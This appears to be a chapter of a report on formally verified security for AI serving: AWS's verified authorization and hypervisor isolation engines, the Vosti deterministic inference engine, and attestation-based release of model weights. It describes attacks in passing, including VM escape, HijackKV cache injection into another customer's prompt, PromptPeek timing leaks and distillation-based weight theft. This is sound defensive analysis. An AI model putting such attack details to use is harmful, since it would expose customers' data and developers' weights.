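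The old engine was written in Java, and the tools for verifying Java did not work well on it, so the team rewrote the engine in Dafny and built a translator from Dafny to Java. They made the generated Java readable so that the people who ran the old engine could review it without learning Dafny.

The finished engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny, which translate to 3,303 lines of Java. The specification and proofs add 11,570 lines. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard library behaves, which the proofs assume are correct. Nobody has proved the Dafny-to-Java translator correct either. The library and the translator are both part of the engine's trusted computing base, and the team relied on testing and code review to check them.

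### Comparing the new engine with the old one

Customers had built their systems around the old engine's behavior, including undocumented details. The new engine had to reproduce that behavior, and no proof could show that the specification captured it.

The team first ran an early version of the specification and the old engine on the same generated policies and requests. They wrote generators that usually produced matching pairs, because hardly any purely random requests would match a policy, and both engines would refuse the rest at once, making the test useless. After about three person-months, the comparison had exposed 13 differences, and the team corrected the specification.

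Throughout 2023, the new engine ran in shadow mode, computing answers for comparison while the old engine still decided every real request. The team began with 0.1 percent of requests and gradually raised the share to 100 percent. They found seven more mismatches, all caused by errors in the specification, not in the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the specification simple, and the new code followed it. The old engine kept milliseconds, so the two engines could disagree about a request made within a second of a policy's time limit.

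The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. At a billion requests a second, that is about 12 days of traffic. An error that affected one request in 10^16 would probably have gone undetected in this test, yet it would occur about three times a year. Given its assumptions, the proof rules out such errors in the code, but it can't rule them out in the specification.

AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024. It kept the old one running as the shadow for a month, found no differences, and then turned it off. The average time per decision fell by about 65 percent across AWS's services. Chakarov and colleagues attribute part of this to the proofs, which let engineers confirm that an optimization didn't change any answers. They report that the specification, code and proofs took a third of the total effort, the translator took another third, and testing took the rest. A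 developer that wants to replace an existing access check with a proved one should probably budget for testing as well as proof.

### Proofs that break

Dafny passes most of the proof work to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for proofs of logical formulas. Engineers call a proof brittle when a small change can alter the search and make the solver fail on a formula it previously proved, even though the change doesn't affect whether the formula is true.

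As the project grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof. Chakarov and colleagues report that this delayed deployments by up to 14 days. A broken proof doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong, but engineers have to investigate to find out. In access control, such a delay could be serious if the change fixes a security flaw, because the operator has to either leave the flawed version running or release the fix without a complete proof.

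The team first moved all verification to a standard cloud environment, which also cut the time for a full check from 30 minutes to under 10. They then added an automatic test that repeats each proof with different random settings and flags those whose computing effort varies widely. Finally, they rewrote the worst proofs, writing out more of the reasoning by hand so that the solver had less to do. In the module that handles text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of brittle proof obligations fell from 41 to 4.

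### Splitting the isolation code from the hypervisor

An authorization engine can't protect weights from someone who reads them directly from memory. On a shared machine, the hypervisor is supposed to prevent this. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, the researcher Paulos Yibelo escaped from a virtual machine in 2026 through a flaw in KVM, the virtualization software in Linux, and gained full control of the host. An intruder with that control could read or alter the data of every other virtual machine on the host.

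Proving an existing hypervisor correct is hard. According to *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), the Verisoft-XT research project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V but later switched to an idealized hypervisor on a simplified processor. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor, in use since 2017, also contains device drivers and business logic, and its engineers did not design it for verification.

*EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* (Mulligan and Chong, Amazon Science) describes how AWS moved the isolation code into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The design follows the separation kernel, an idea John Rushby named in 1981. A separation kernel enforces the boundaries between compartments, while other software determines what goes in each one. The rest of the hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them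 and allocates their memory, but it can no longer access their data directly. It must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, and the engine checks each one before acting.

According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine's main means of control is a set of stage-two translation tables. A virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, which the processor converts to real ones using that machine's table. If the table has no entry for a piece of memory, the virtual machine can't reach it.

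Suppose virtual machine A keeps the decryption key for a model's weights in memory page 9,000, and an attacker rents virtual machine B on the same computer. The attacker exploits a flaw in a device driver to take over the hypervisor. In the old design, the attacker could then add page 9,000 to B's page table and read the key. In the new design, the attacker controls everything in the hypervisor except the isolation engine, and can only ask the engine to add the page. The engine should refuse because the page belongs to A. The device driver is therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base for A's memory.

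AWS made the engine generally available in June 2026 on machines with Graviton5, its latest general-purpose processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that these were the first machines in a major public cloud to have formally verified hypervisor isolation.

### What the 330,000 lines establish

The team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write the proof with some automated help, and Isabelle checks that each step is logically valid. The isolation engine is written in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. The team defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle's logic so that they could prove theorems about μRust programs.

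Every operation has a contract made up of a precondition, which describes the system's state before the operation, and a postcondition, which describes its state afterwards. The engineers derive the weakest precondition from the code, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the postcondition to hold. For example, if the code computes x + y, the two numbers must be small enough that the result fits in the available space. The engineers then prove that the contract's precondition guarantees the weakest precondition.

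Mulligan and Chong give the example of a virtual processor that requests to switch itself on. It must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns the error code AlreadyOn and changes nothing else. Even the contract for this case is long and complicated, partly because several other checks must succeed before the engine returns this error.

Together the contracts show that the verified operations do what their specification requires, always finish, never stop on a runtime error, and never access memory through an invalid address. Confidentiality and integrity need a separate argument, which relies on a property called noninterference. Let s ~ t mean that an observer can't tell the states s and t apart. Then for every step:

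if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Suppose two machines each have a public register, which anyone can read, and a private one. Both public registers hold 0, but one private register holds 0 and the other holds 1. Each machine then runs a program that sets its public register to 1 if its private register holds 1. Anyone reading the public registers can now tell the machines apart and work out both private values, so the program violates noninterference. The proof shows that the isolation engine's verified operations never leak a virtual machine's private state in this way, except through flows that the specification permits. An auditor should read those permitted flows closely, because the theorem would still be true if they allowed too much.

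The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues said the verified parts included the hypercalls that manage virtual machines, power control, and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. They still had to verify the virtual interrupt controller and the management of PCI devices. Network cards and GPUs normally connect through PCI, so this gap matters for AI. AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, which somewhat overstates a proof that covers most of the core functions of one component.

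Coverage is growing, however. Mulligan counted about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and the figure reached 330,000 six months later. The team also used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks that coordinate work across processors. Verus automatically checks Rust code against a specification. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes its use on key components of the engine.

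### Hardware, side channels and operators

Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. The proofs rest on a mathematical description of the Graviton5 processor, so they apply to the real chip only as far as that description is accurate. A manufacturing fault or an undocumented feature could break the isolation even though every theorem would still be true.

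Another limit is side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through timing. If two virtual machines share a cache, one can time its own memory reads to infer which data the other has recently used. A description of what each instruction computes normally leaves out how long it takes, so a noninterference proof based on it can't exclude this kind of leak. Some proofs include caches, but one that *Secure System Virtualization* cites covered an idealized hypervisor and an abstract model of the cache.

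According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS assigns hardware so that two customers' virtual machines never share a processor core's threads or its L1 and L2 caches, the small, fast memories closest to the core. This rules out attacks that need such sharing, but not all side channels, because the cores on a chip usually share other parts, such as the path to main memory.

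A developer may also worry about the cloud company's own staff. Wilson (2026) states in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that AWS operators cannot log in to a host or read a virtual machine's memory, and that AWS authenticates and logs every use of its administrative interfaces. He presents this as a way to run AI models without exposing their weights to operators. The isolation proof supports only part of that claim, and the rest depends on the design of the hardware and software, AWS's contract terms, and a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group.

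The engine also doesn't yet protect most weights in use. AWS introduced it on a general-purpose processor, but developers usually serve large models on GPUs or other AI chips. For now, a developer could use it to isolate a gateway, a log, or the service that releases decryption keys.

Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could check the whole proof, which was then about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour. With that access, an auditor could repeat the check and spend the remaining time on the specification and assumptions, which need human judgment. The auditor would also need evidence that AWS's servers run the same version of the code.

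### The cost compared with seL4

Both Amazon projects followed seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) that was the first demonstration that such proofs were feasible for realistic systems. When its developers announced their proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C. The refinement proof, which shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, took about 165,000 lines, or 19 per line of code. Amazon's authorization engine needed about five lines of proof per line of code. Its task is easier because it only turns policies and a request into an answer, while a kernel manages memory and hardware. The SMT solver also saved the engineers a lot of writing, though brittle proofs offset some of that saving.

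The seL4 developers have seen no bugs in the verified parts of the code, according to Amazon Science. They still test the unverified parts, as well as assumptions that nobody can express formally.

The seL4 developers reported that one large change, which added interrupts and memory address space management, took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. A program that changed that much every month would need 18 to 24 people just to keep its proof up to date. The seL4 proofs were written by hand, and better automation should reduce the work. Even so, it makes sense to put the access check in a small component that rarely changes, and to keep fast-changing code such as an inference engine outside it.

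### A correct engine with a wrong policy

Suppose the developer in the earlier example starts saving training checkpoints in a new folder, weights/checkpoints/, and nobody updates the policy. Ana asks to read a checkpoint of the unreleased model-8. Statement 1 matches because its star covers every folder under weights/. Statement 2 doesn't match because it covers only the unreleased folder. The engine returns "allow", so Ana can copy a model the developer meant to keep from her. All 52 lemmas still hold, and the engine has applied the policy exactly as written.

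The proof still makes the mistake easier to find and fix. An investigator doesn't have to wonder whether the engine malfunctioned, and can find the cause by reading two statements. Given the original policies and the full request, the investigator can also work out what the engine must have answered at the time. Adding a Deny statement for weights/checkpoints/* will block the folder, whatever the other statements allow. A better policy would have let Ana read only weights/released/*, so that the engine refused access to any new folder by default.

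Real policies are much harder to read than this one. AWS has several types of policy that can interact, and *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of these interactions and a tool to analyze them. Cedar, an open-source policy language, also allows automated analysis. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Cedar, gives the example of checking that a rewritten policy preserves existing permissions. That check would catch a careless edit but not the checkpoint error, because the policy stayed the same while the contents of the store changed. To find that error, someone would have to check whether Ana can read any unreleased model, and know which folders contain one.

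The engine also doesn't verify the principal's identity, so a thief with Ana's credentials can do whatever she is allowed to do. It has no effect on a service that doesn't call it. An auditor who accepts the proof can spend less time on the engine's code, but still has to check the policies, how the system identifies people, and whether every route to the weights passes through the engine.

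## vLLM and Vosti: trying to specify a whole serving stack

AWS's authorization engine only has to turn policies and a request into an answer, which its engineers could specify in a few lines. An inference engine is much harder to specify because it processes many customers' requests at once, on the same GPU and in the same memory, and keeps changing how it divides up the work to save time. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, both work this way.

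Engineers can specify the calculation a model should perform, or a narrower rule, such as that one customer's request must never change another customer's answer. They can't specify the right answer to every question a customer might ask, because nobody can write them all down. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower rule in *Vosti*. They built an inference engine of the same name and used verification software to prove that a request's output doesn't depend on what else the engine is doing.

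### How requests share a GPU

For each position in a text, a model computes a list of scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler uses them to pick the next token, often with some randomness. To compute the logits, the model needs two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier position. These don't change once computed, so the serving engine keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache in GPU memory. It fills the cache for the whole prompt in a phase called prefill, then produces the answer one token at a time in the decode phase.

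Suppose a law firm sends a contract of 6,000 tokens while a travel agency is halfway through receiving an answer. Four techniques let the engine serve both efficiently, and each gives one request some influence over how the engine computes the other:

- Continuous batching runs both requests through the GPU together and lets requests join or leave at every step. The engine may choose different GPU code for a larger batch, so the law firm's arrival can change how it computes the agency's logits.
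- Chunked prefill splits the contract into pieces, for example twelve pieces of up to 512 tokens, so that the agency doesn't have to wait for all of it. The size of each piece can depend on how busy the engine is.
- A paged KV cache stores keys and values in fixed-size pages scattered through memory, with a table that lists each request's pages. When memory runs short, the engine discards some pages and recomputes them later. A mistake in a table could direct one customer's request to another customer's pages.
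- Prefix reuse lets a request use pages that an earlier request filled, if both prompts begin with the same tokens. If a page holds 16 tokens and two prompts share their first 40, the later request can reuse two full pages. Part of the law firm's answer may then come from numbers the engine computed for somebody else.

These choices should affect only speed, but they can also change the logits, because a GPU rounds after each addition, so the order of additions matters. On a calculator that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the sampler picks, which may change the rest of the answer.

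Mistakes in cache reuse are more dangerous. Some engines reuse a passage's cached values wherever the passage appears in a prompt, even though those values depend on the text before it. HijackKV, an attack published in 2026, exploits this shortcut. According to Qin and colleagues, the attacker's text can enter another customer's request through the cached values.

### A definition of deterministic inference

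Qin and colleagues first fix a configuration *W*, which includes the weights, the number formats, and everything else about the hardware and software that affects the results. Each time the engine produces a token for a request, it records the exact bits of the logits and the token chosen. For a request *r* in a run *T* of the engine, view(r, T) is the list of *r*'s records in order. The list therefore omits other customers' records and any steps in which *r* produced nothing.

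The engine is deterministic if the following holds for any two runs under the same *W* and any two requests that start with the same prompt and sampler state:

view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁)

Here a ≤ b means that list *a* is the beginning of list *b*. The runs may start from any state the engine can reach, with any other requests under way and any old data in the cache. For example, if the law firm's request produces 200 tokens on a quiet night and the same request has produced 80 so far on a busy afternoon, the 80 afternoon records must match the first 80 night records bit for bit.

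The definition doesn't require the engine to start or finish a request, or to return a correct answer. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned only zeros would satisfy the definition.

Determinism could still help an auditor, who could rerun a logged request and compare the results. If the engine is deterministic, a mismatch means that the log is wrong, the configuration has changed, or a component the proof relies on has failed, whereas a mismatch in an ordinary engine might be due to rounding. To repeat the run, the auditor would need the prompt, the initial sampler state, and access to the same configuration.

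Customers have little evidence of this kind. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of models offered as services. It defines service integrity to mean that the outputs are close enough to those of the model the customer contracted for and that the bill matches the published price of the tokens used. Only 13.3 percent of the studies concentrated on service integrity, accountability, or availability and cost, while 44.2 percent concentrated on whether models behave as their providers promise.

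### Comparing logits in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode and SGLang a deterministic mode, both meant to keep execution details from changing the results. Qin and colleagues tested them on one Nvidia H200 GPU by comparing logits in four ways:

- Batching: they ran each prompt alone and then in batches of different sizes and orders.
- Chunking: they processed the same prompt whole and in pieces.
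- Prefill against decode: they generated an answer token by token, then gave a separate engine the prompt and answer as a single text.
- Prefix reuse: they ran a prompt with an empty cache and again after another request had filled part of it.

They used two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. The table gives the number of exact matches for Gemma3-4B. FA3 is FlashAttention 3, a library that computes attention, the step that combines the cached keys and values. Triton is a language for writing GPU programs.

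| Engine and mode | Attention code | Batching (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | FA3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
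| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The special modes did much better on Llama3.1-8B. vLLM's mode matched on every comparison, whichever attention code it used, and so did SGLang's with FA3. With Triton, SGLang's mode matched on only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, but on 13 of the 14 for prefix reuse. A developer who tested only vLLM's mode on Llama might have concluded that it was deterministic in general.

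Some of the Gemma mismatches come from a feature that limits certain layers to a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to enforce the window, and the result also affects how it divides up the calculation. One customer's long document can therefore change the last digits of the logits for another customer in the same batch. In SGLang's Triton code, prefill and decode use different algorithms. Qin and colleagues say such differences aren't necessarily bugs, since they may not matter for the intended use.

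Vosti passed the same 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, or 5,488 in all. The largest model had 31 billion parameters. Since no set of tests can cover every combination of requests, the general claim depends on two proofs, one about the engine and one about the programs it runs on the GPU.

### The engine proof

Vosti's engine is written in Rust, and Qin and colleagues verified it with Verus, the tool that AWS used on parts of its isolation engine. The proof centers on an invariant, a condition that must hold after every step. For each stored text prefix *q* and each position *p* in it:

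cache[slot(q, p)] = KV(W, tokens(q), p)

The right-hand side is the key and value that the model would compute for that position starting from an empty cache. Each cached entry must equal this result, whichever customer's request put it there.

An empty cache satisfies this condition. The researchers then proved that if the condition holds before a step, it holds afterwards, and any logits the step produces depend only on *W* and the request's own text so far. By induction, this is true of every step in every run. The sampler adds nothing from outside, because its choice depends only on the logits and a state that belongs to the request.

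To make the proof possible, Qin and colleagues restricted how the engine handles its cache. A cache manager usually finds reusable pages by hash. Vosti also compares the actual tokens, their depth in the text and the page before them, so it can't reuse the wrong page when two different prompts have the same hash. Each request writes new values only to private space, never to shared pages. A step can reuse only pages that were complete before it began.

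The engine also must not discard a page that another page still refers to. Suppose requests A and B begin with the same text, stored on page 7, and continue on pages 2 and 9 respectively. When A has finished, the engine may discard page 2, but it must keep page 7 as long as page 9 refers to it. Otherwise it could put different text on page 7 and leave page 9 attached to the wrong beginning.

### The GPU proof and where the two meet

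A GPU program is called a kernel. One of the main kernels multiplies matrices. Each row of its input matrix represents one token, and a batch combines rows from several requests. Qin and colleagues compare two runs of this kernel, one with any number of rows and one with a single row. If row *x* of the batch equals the single row, and the weights are the same, then row *x* of the result must equal the single-row result bit for bit. The other rows can contain anything, so the requirement covers every possible combination of requests from other customers.

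The researchers wrote a separate verifier for these kernels. It pairs up the operations that contribute to the chosen row in the two runs, and checks that they occur in the same order with the same inputs. It doesn't need to calculate any sums. For example, if each result adds up 4,096 products in groups of 64, both runs take 64 steps in the same order. The group size depends on the model, not the batch, so server load can't change it. Z3, an SMT solver, checks the conditions on ranges and indices.

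Attention takes more work because the same token can be in a different row in each run. If the engine is processing *m* tokens out of a text that is now *n* tokens long, row *i* stands for position

p = n − m + i

counting from zero. When the engine prefills 100 tokens at once, the last is row 99, at position 100 − 100 + 99 = 99. If it processes that token alone during decode, the token is in row 0, at position 100 − 1 + 0 = 99. The proof requires the two outputs to match.

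A prefill run may also process later tokens that this position isn't allowed to use. Vosti's kernel leaves the position's running totals unchanged during those steps, and the verifier proves this. In vLLM's batch-invariant Triton code, a similar step could replace a running maximum of minus infinity with zero, which affected later rounding.

The two proofs share a function that represents one GPU operation on one request's data. The engine proof treats this function as a black box and shows that the operation receives the right data. The kernel proof shows that the real GPU call returns the function's value whatever else is in the batch. However, no software checks that the two proofs fit together. Qin and colleagues translated the kernel guarantees into assumptions for Verus, and an auditor has to trust the translation.

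### Speed, size and what stays trusted

During decode, Vosti produced 1.36 to 3.19 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. It was slower than both vLLM and SGLang at prefill. In a simulated workload of four long sessions with six turns each, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both engines. This workload favored Vosti because decode took up more than 90 percent of its running time. The slowdown would be greater for a service that mostly reads long documents and returns short answers.

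The engine has 14,043 lines of code, 876 lines of specification and 64,952 lines of proof. That is about 4.6 lines of proof for each line of code, close to the ratio for Amazon's authorization engine and far below the 19 for seL4. Only 168 lines of the specification define determinism, and the other 708 describe how outside operations should behave. Verus checks the engine proof in 53 seconds on a large server, so an auditor could easily repeat the check.

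These figures leave out 3,028 lines of GPU kernels and the kernel verifier, whose 17,182 lines make it larger than the engine. Nobody has proved the verifier correct. Vosti's trusted computing base also includes:

- the Triton compiler, which turns the kernels into GPU instructions, and the GPU that executes them;
- the translation between the two proofs, including the way each represents the data in memory;
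- the assumed behavior of certain calls to CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its GPUs;
- the assumption that the numbers in the attention calculation stay finite.

The last assumption matters because an excluded token has a weight of zero, and in floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity is not zero. An infinite value in an excluded token could therefore affect the output, and Vosti doesn't check for this at runtime.

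A more serious limit for frontier models is that Vosti runs on a single GPU, while developers usually spread large models across many. Combining partial results from several GPUs requires more additions, and their order must stay fixed too. Vosti also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. Some of these models limit how many tokens a subnetwork will accept from a batch, so other customers' tokens can change how the model processes yours. Developers would have to change how such a model assigns tokens before anyone could prove it deterministic in this sense.

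### What determinism means for privacy

Noninterference, which AWS proved step by step for its isolation engine, can also describe whole runs of an inference engine. Let *a* be the requests of one customer, *b* the requests of everyone else, and Obs(a, b) everything the first customer can observe. Then noninterference requires

Obs(a, b) = Obs(a, b′) for all a, b and b′

If nothing the other customers do can change what the law firm sees, the law firm can't learn anything about them.

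The strength of the requirement depends on what counts as observable. If Obs includes only the logits and tokens of the law firm's answers, Vosti's theorem comes very close to the requirement. The law firm's records must agree in any two runs, up to the point both have reached, whatever other customers sent or left in the cache. So if the trusted parts work, no other customer's text can reach the law firm's answers through a mixed-up page or a wrongly reused value.

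But the definition lets one list of records be longer than the other, so how far an answer has progressed may depend on other customers' requests. Attackers can use such differences in timing. PromptPeek, an attack published in 2025, reconstructs other users' prompts from the order in which an engine serves requests. Prompts that match something in a shared cache may be served sooner, so an attacker can send several guesses and see which comes back first. Qin and colleagues state that Vosti doesn't protect against this.

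The attack is dangerous because the attacker can guess a secret in stages. If a secret has ten words, each from a list of 1,000, guessing it all at once could take 10^30 attempts, but guessing one word at a time takes at most 10,000. An engine that reuses only full pages forces the attacker to guess a whole page at once, although this may not help much if the page is a standard form with only a name missing. A developer could give each customer a separate prefix cache, but would then have to compute common prefixes once per customer. The customers would also still share a GPU, and one could notice when it was busy.

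The theorem doesn't cover the caller's identity either. By design, the definition compares requests only by prompt and sampler state, not by who sent them. If the gateway accepts a stolen API key, or sends the law firm's answer to the travel agency, Vosti has still computed that answer as the theorem requires. Authorization has to happen before a request enters the engine, and the gateway has to deliver the answer to the right caller.

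### Why weight secrecy needs a different rule

It might seem natural to protect the weights in the same way, by requiring that customers see the same thing whichever weights *w* the engine uses:

Obs(a, w) = Obs(a, w′) for all a, w and w′

No useful model can meet this requirement, because an engine could satisfy it only by ignoring the model's weights. Every answer is supposed to depend on the weights, since they make one model's answers better than another's.

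A weaker rule would let the weights affect what customers see only through the model's proper calculation. If two sets of weights gave the same logits for every text a customer submitted, the customer shouldn't be able to tell them apart. The rule would forbid an engine from copying part of the weight file into its answer when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Determinism alone doesn't forbid this, since such an engine could give the same answer every time.

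The weaker rule still allows distillation, and Zhou and colleagues list theft of proprietary weights through the API among known attacks. A developer therefore also needs to limit how much customers can learn from the permitted outputs. An output of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^n possible weight files. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token in an answer carries at most about 17 bits. If the interface returned every logit, at 16 bits each, the ceiling would rise to about 2 million bits per token, or 120,000 times as much. The developer therefore has to consider both what the interface returns and the total amount of data that leaves the network.

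### Donaldson's clean specification

Proving the weaker rule requires defining the calculation the model should perform. Vosti's proof doesn't define it, because it treats the GPU operations as black boxes. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that inference is unusually well suited to such a definition because, unlike most large software, it has "a clean specification". The next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the tokens before it. Engineers would then have to prove that a fast engine that uses batching and caching still computes that function.

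Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and EPFL, a Swiss university, recently began a project called Keystone to build such an engine with the help of AI. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the project. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA also invited red teams to apply to test the results by attacking them.

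The claim is convincing for the model itself, but a GPU rounds numbers that the mathematical function treats as exact. The specification must therefore either allow some error or fix the order of every operation. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the engine only with itself.

But Donaldson's reasons for the project also include his worries about attacks that make a service unavailable and about failures of isolation between customers whose requests share a GPU. An engine could compute every token correctly and still stall for an hour, or reveal a prompt through its timing. Keystone would need further specifications to rule these out, and larger specifications can take much more work to prove. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long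 would need a proof four times as long.

The gateway applies the company's decisions about accounts, quotas, prices and banned uses, which can change from week to week, so it has no comparable function to compute. Engineers could prove that it never forwards a request without a valid key, much as AWS did for its policies. But they couldn't prove that a filter blocks dangerous questions, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a dangerous question.

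The engine depends on the GPU's drivers, firmware and compiler. Donaldson spent years trying to verify GPU programs before he turned to fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs to make it fail. He applied it to compilers for graphics programs, and Google bought the company he founded on that work. In his experience, fuzzing could handle systems with millions of lines of code, where formal methods struggled, and it found bugs that developers quickly fixed. An auditor should therefore ask for test results on the compiler and drivers as well as any proof about the engine.

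### AI systems that find flaws and write proofs

AI has made flaws in these unproved layers easier to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. All were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. The researchers gave a model the unpatched code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input that the patched and unpatched versions handled differently.

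Given only the source code to review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some newer models recalled many of the older bugs from their training data, which inflates the improvement. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found 0, 1 and 5, which is still a clear rise, though on very few bugs.

The researchers also tried telling Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code was supposed to follow. This raised its score from 11 to 20 for code review, and from 8 to all 21 when it instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct. So a written specification seems useful even if nobody proves anything with it, because reviewers can learn from it what to look for, though attackers can too.

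In a separate round, the researchers found new flaws in software that other protections depend on. A flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before running it, could have let unverified firmware run. Another flaw was in the Rust compiler. Vosti and Amazon's isolation engine are both written in Rust, so their proofs depend on that compiler, although a given compiler bug affects only some programs.

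Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number he considered representative of the industry. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) warns that AI is also speeding up attacks and proposes that experts from different sectors meet in cycles of four to six weeks to produce guidance for operators.

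AI can also write the proofs, which used to take the most work. Donaldson found the models of late 2025 markedly better, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. He notes that nobody has to trust the model, because the proof assistant rejects any invalid step. A model's mistakes waste time but don't produce a false theorem. In 2026, an Anthropic model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. That is 200 times the length of Vosti's engine proof. But those lines concern pure mathematics, and Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify software is significantly harder.

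Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't require trusting the compiler. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, adds that the proofs cover 239 entry points and apply only to single-threaded programs on one type of processor. A serving stack runs many threads across GPUs and CPUs, so it is well beyond the scope of these proofs for now.

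A smaller test concerns WireGuard, which has proofs for its protocol but not for most of its Linux code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan, which RAND conceived and funded, to verify about 1,200 lines of the handshake code with AI assistance. If the plan succeeds, it will prove that the handshake code running in Linux follows the protocol and handles memory safely.

In all these projects, someone still has to decide what to prove. This was easier for the 123 libraries because Claude could turn their existing fuzz tests into specifications, and nearly everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash. The operators of a serving stack would have to agree on less obvious questions, such as how much one customer may learn from another's timing and how much any customer may learn about the weights.

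## Confidential inference: releasing weights only to code that has been checked

A proof about an inference engine helps a developer only if the developer's servers run that exact engine. On a rented server, the cloud company controls the operating system, so it could replace the engine or read the weights from memory. Confidential computing gives the developer hardware evidence of which program is running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a processor mode that shields the program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Debugging tools don't work inside an enclave.

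Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies this to AI models. In its design, a key service releases the weights' decryption key only to an enclave running approved code. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study of weight security.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer rents a GPU server to run a new model:

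1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the key service. Both encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A loader program on the server starts an enclave from an image, a file that contains the inference engine and the software it needs. The hardware computes hashes of this software, called measurements.
3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation report containing the measurements and the temporary public key.
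4. The enclave sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved images.
5. If they match, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and returns it.
6. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its shielded memory.
7. The enclave sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

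With *m* for the measurements and *pk* for the temporary public key, the central steps are:

- report = SIGN(hardware key, m ‖ pk)
- reply = ENCRYPT(pk, data key), if m is on the approved list

The cloud company's loader relays these messages and can block them, but it can't decrypt the reply. If the loader put its own public key in the report, the signature would no longer match. If it sent an old report from a genuine enclave, only that enclave could open the reply.

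Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar sequence in which a separate attestation service compares the measurements with known-good values. The GPU also supplies evidence. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private signing key that is fused into the chip during manufacturing and that no software can read. A developer could instead attach a GPU without these features to an enclave on the CPU, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't completely secure, partly because data would travel to the GPU unencrypted.

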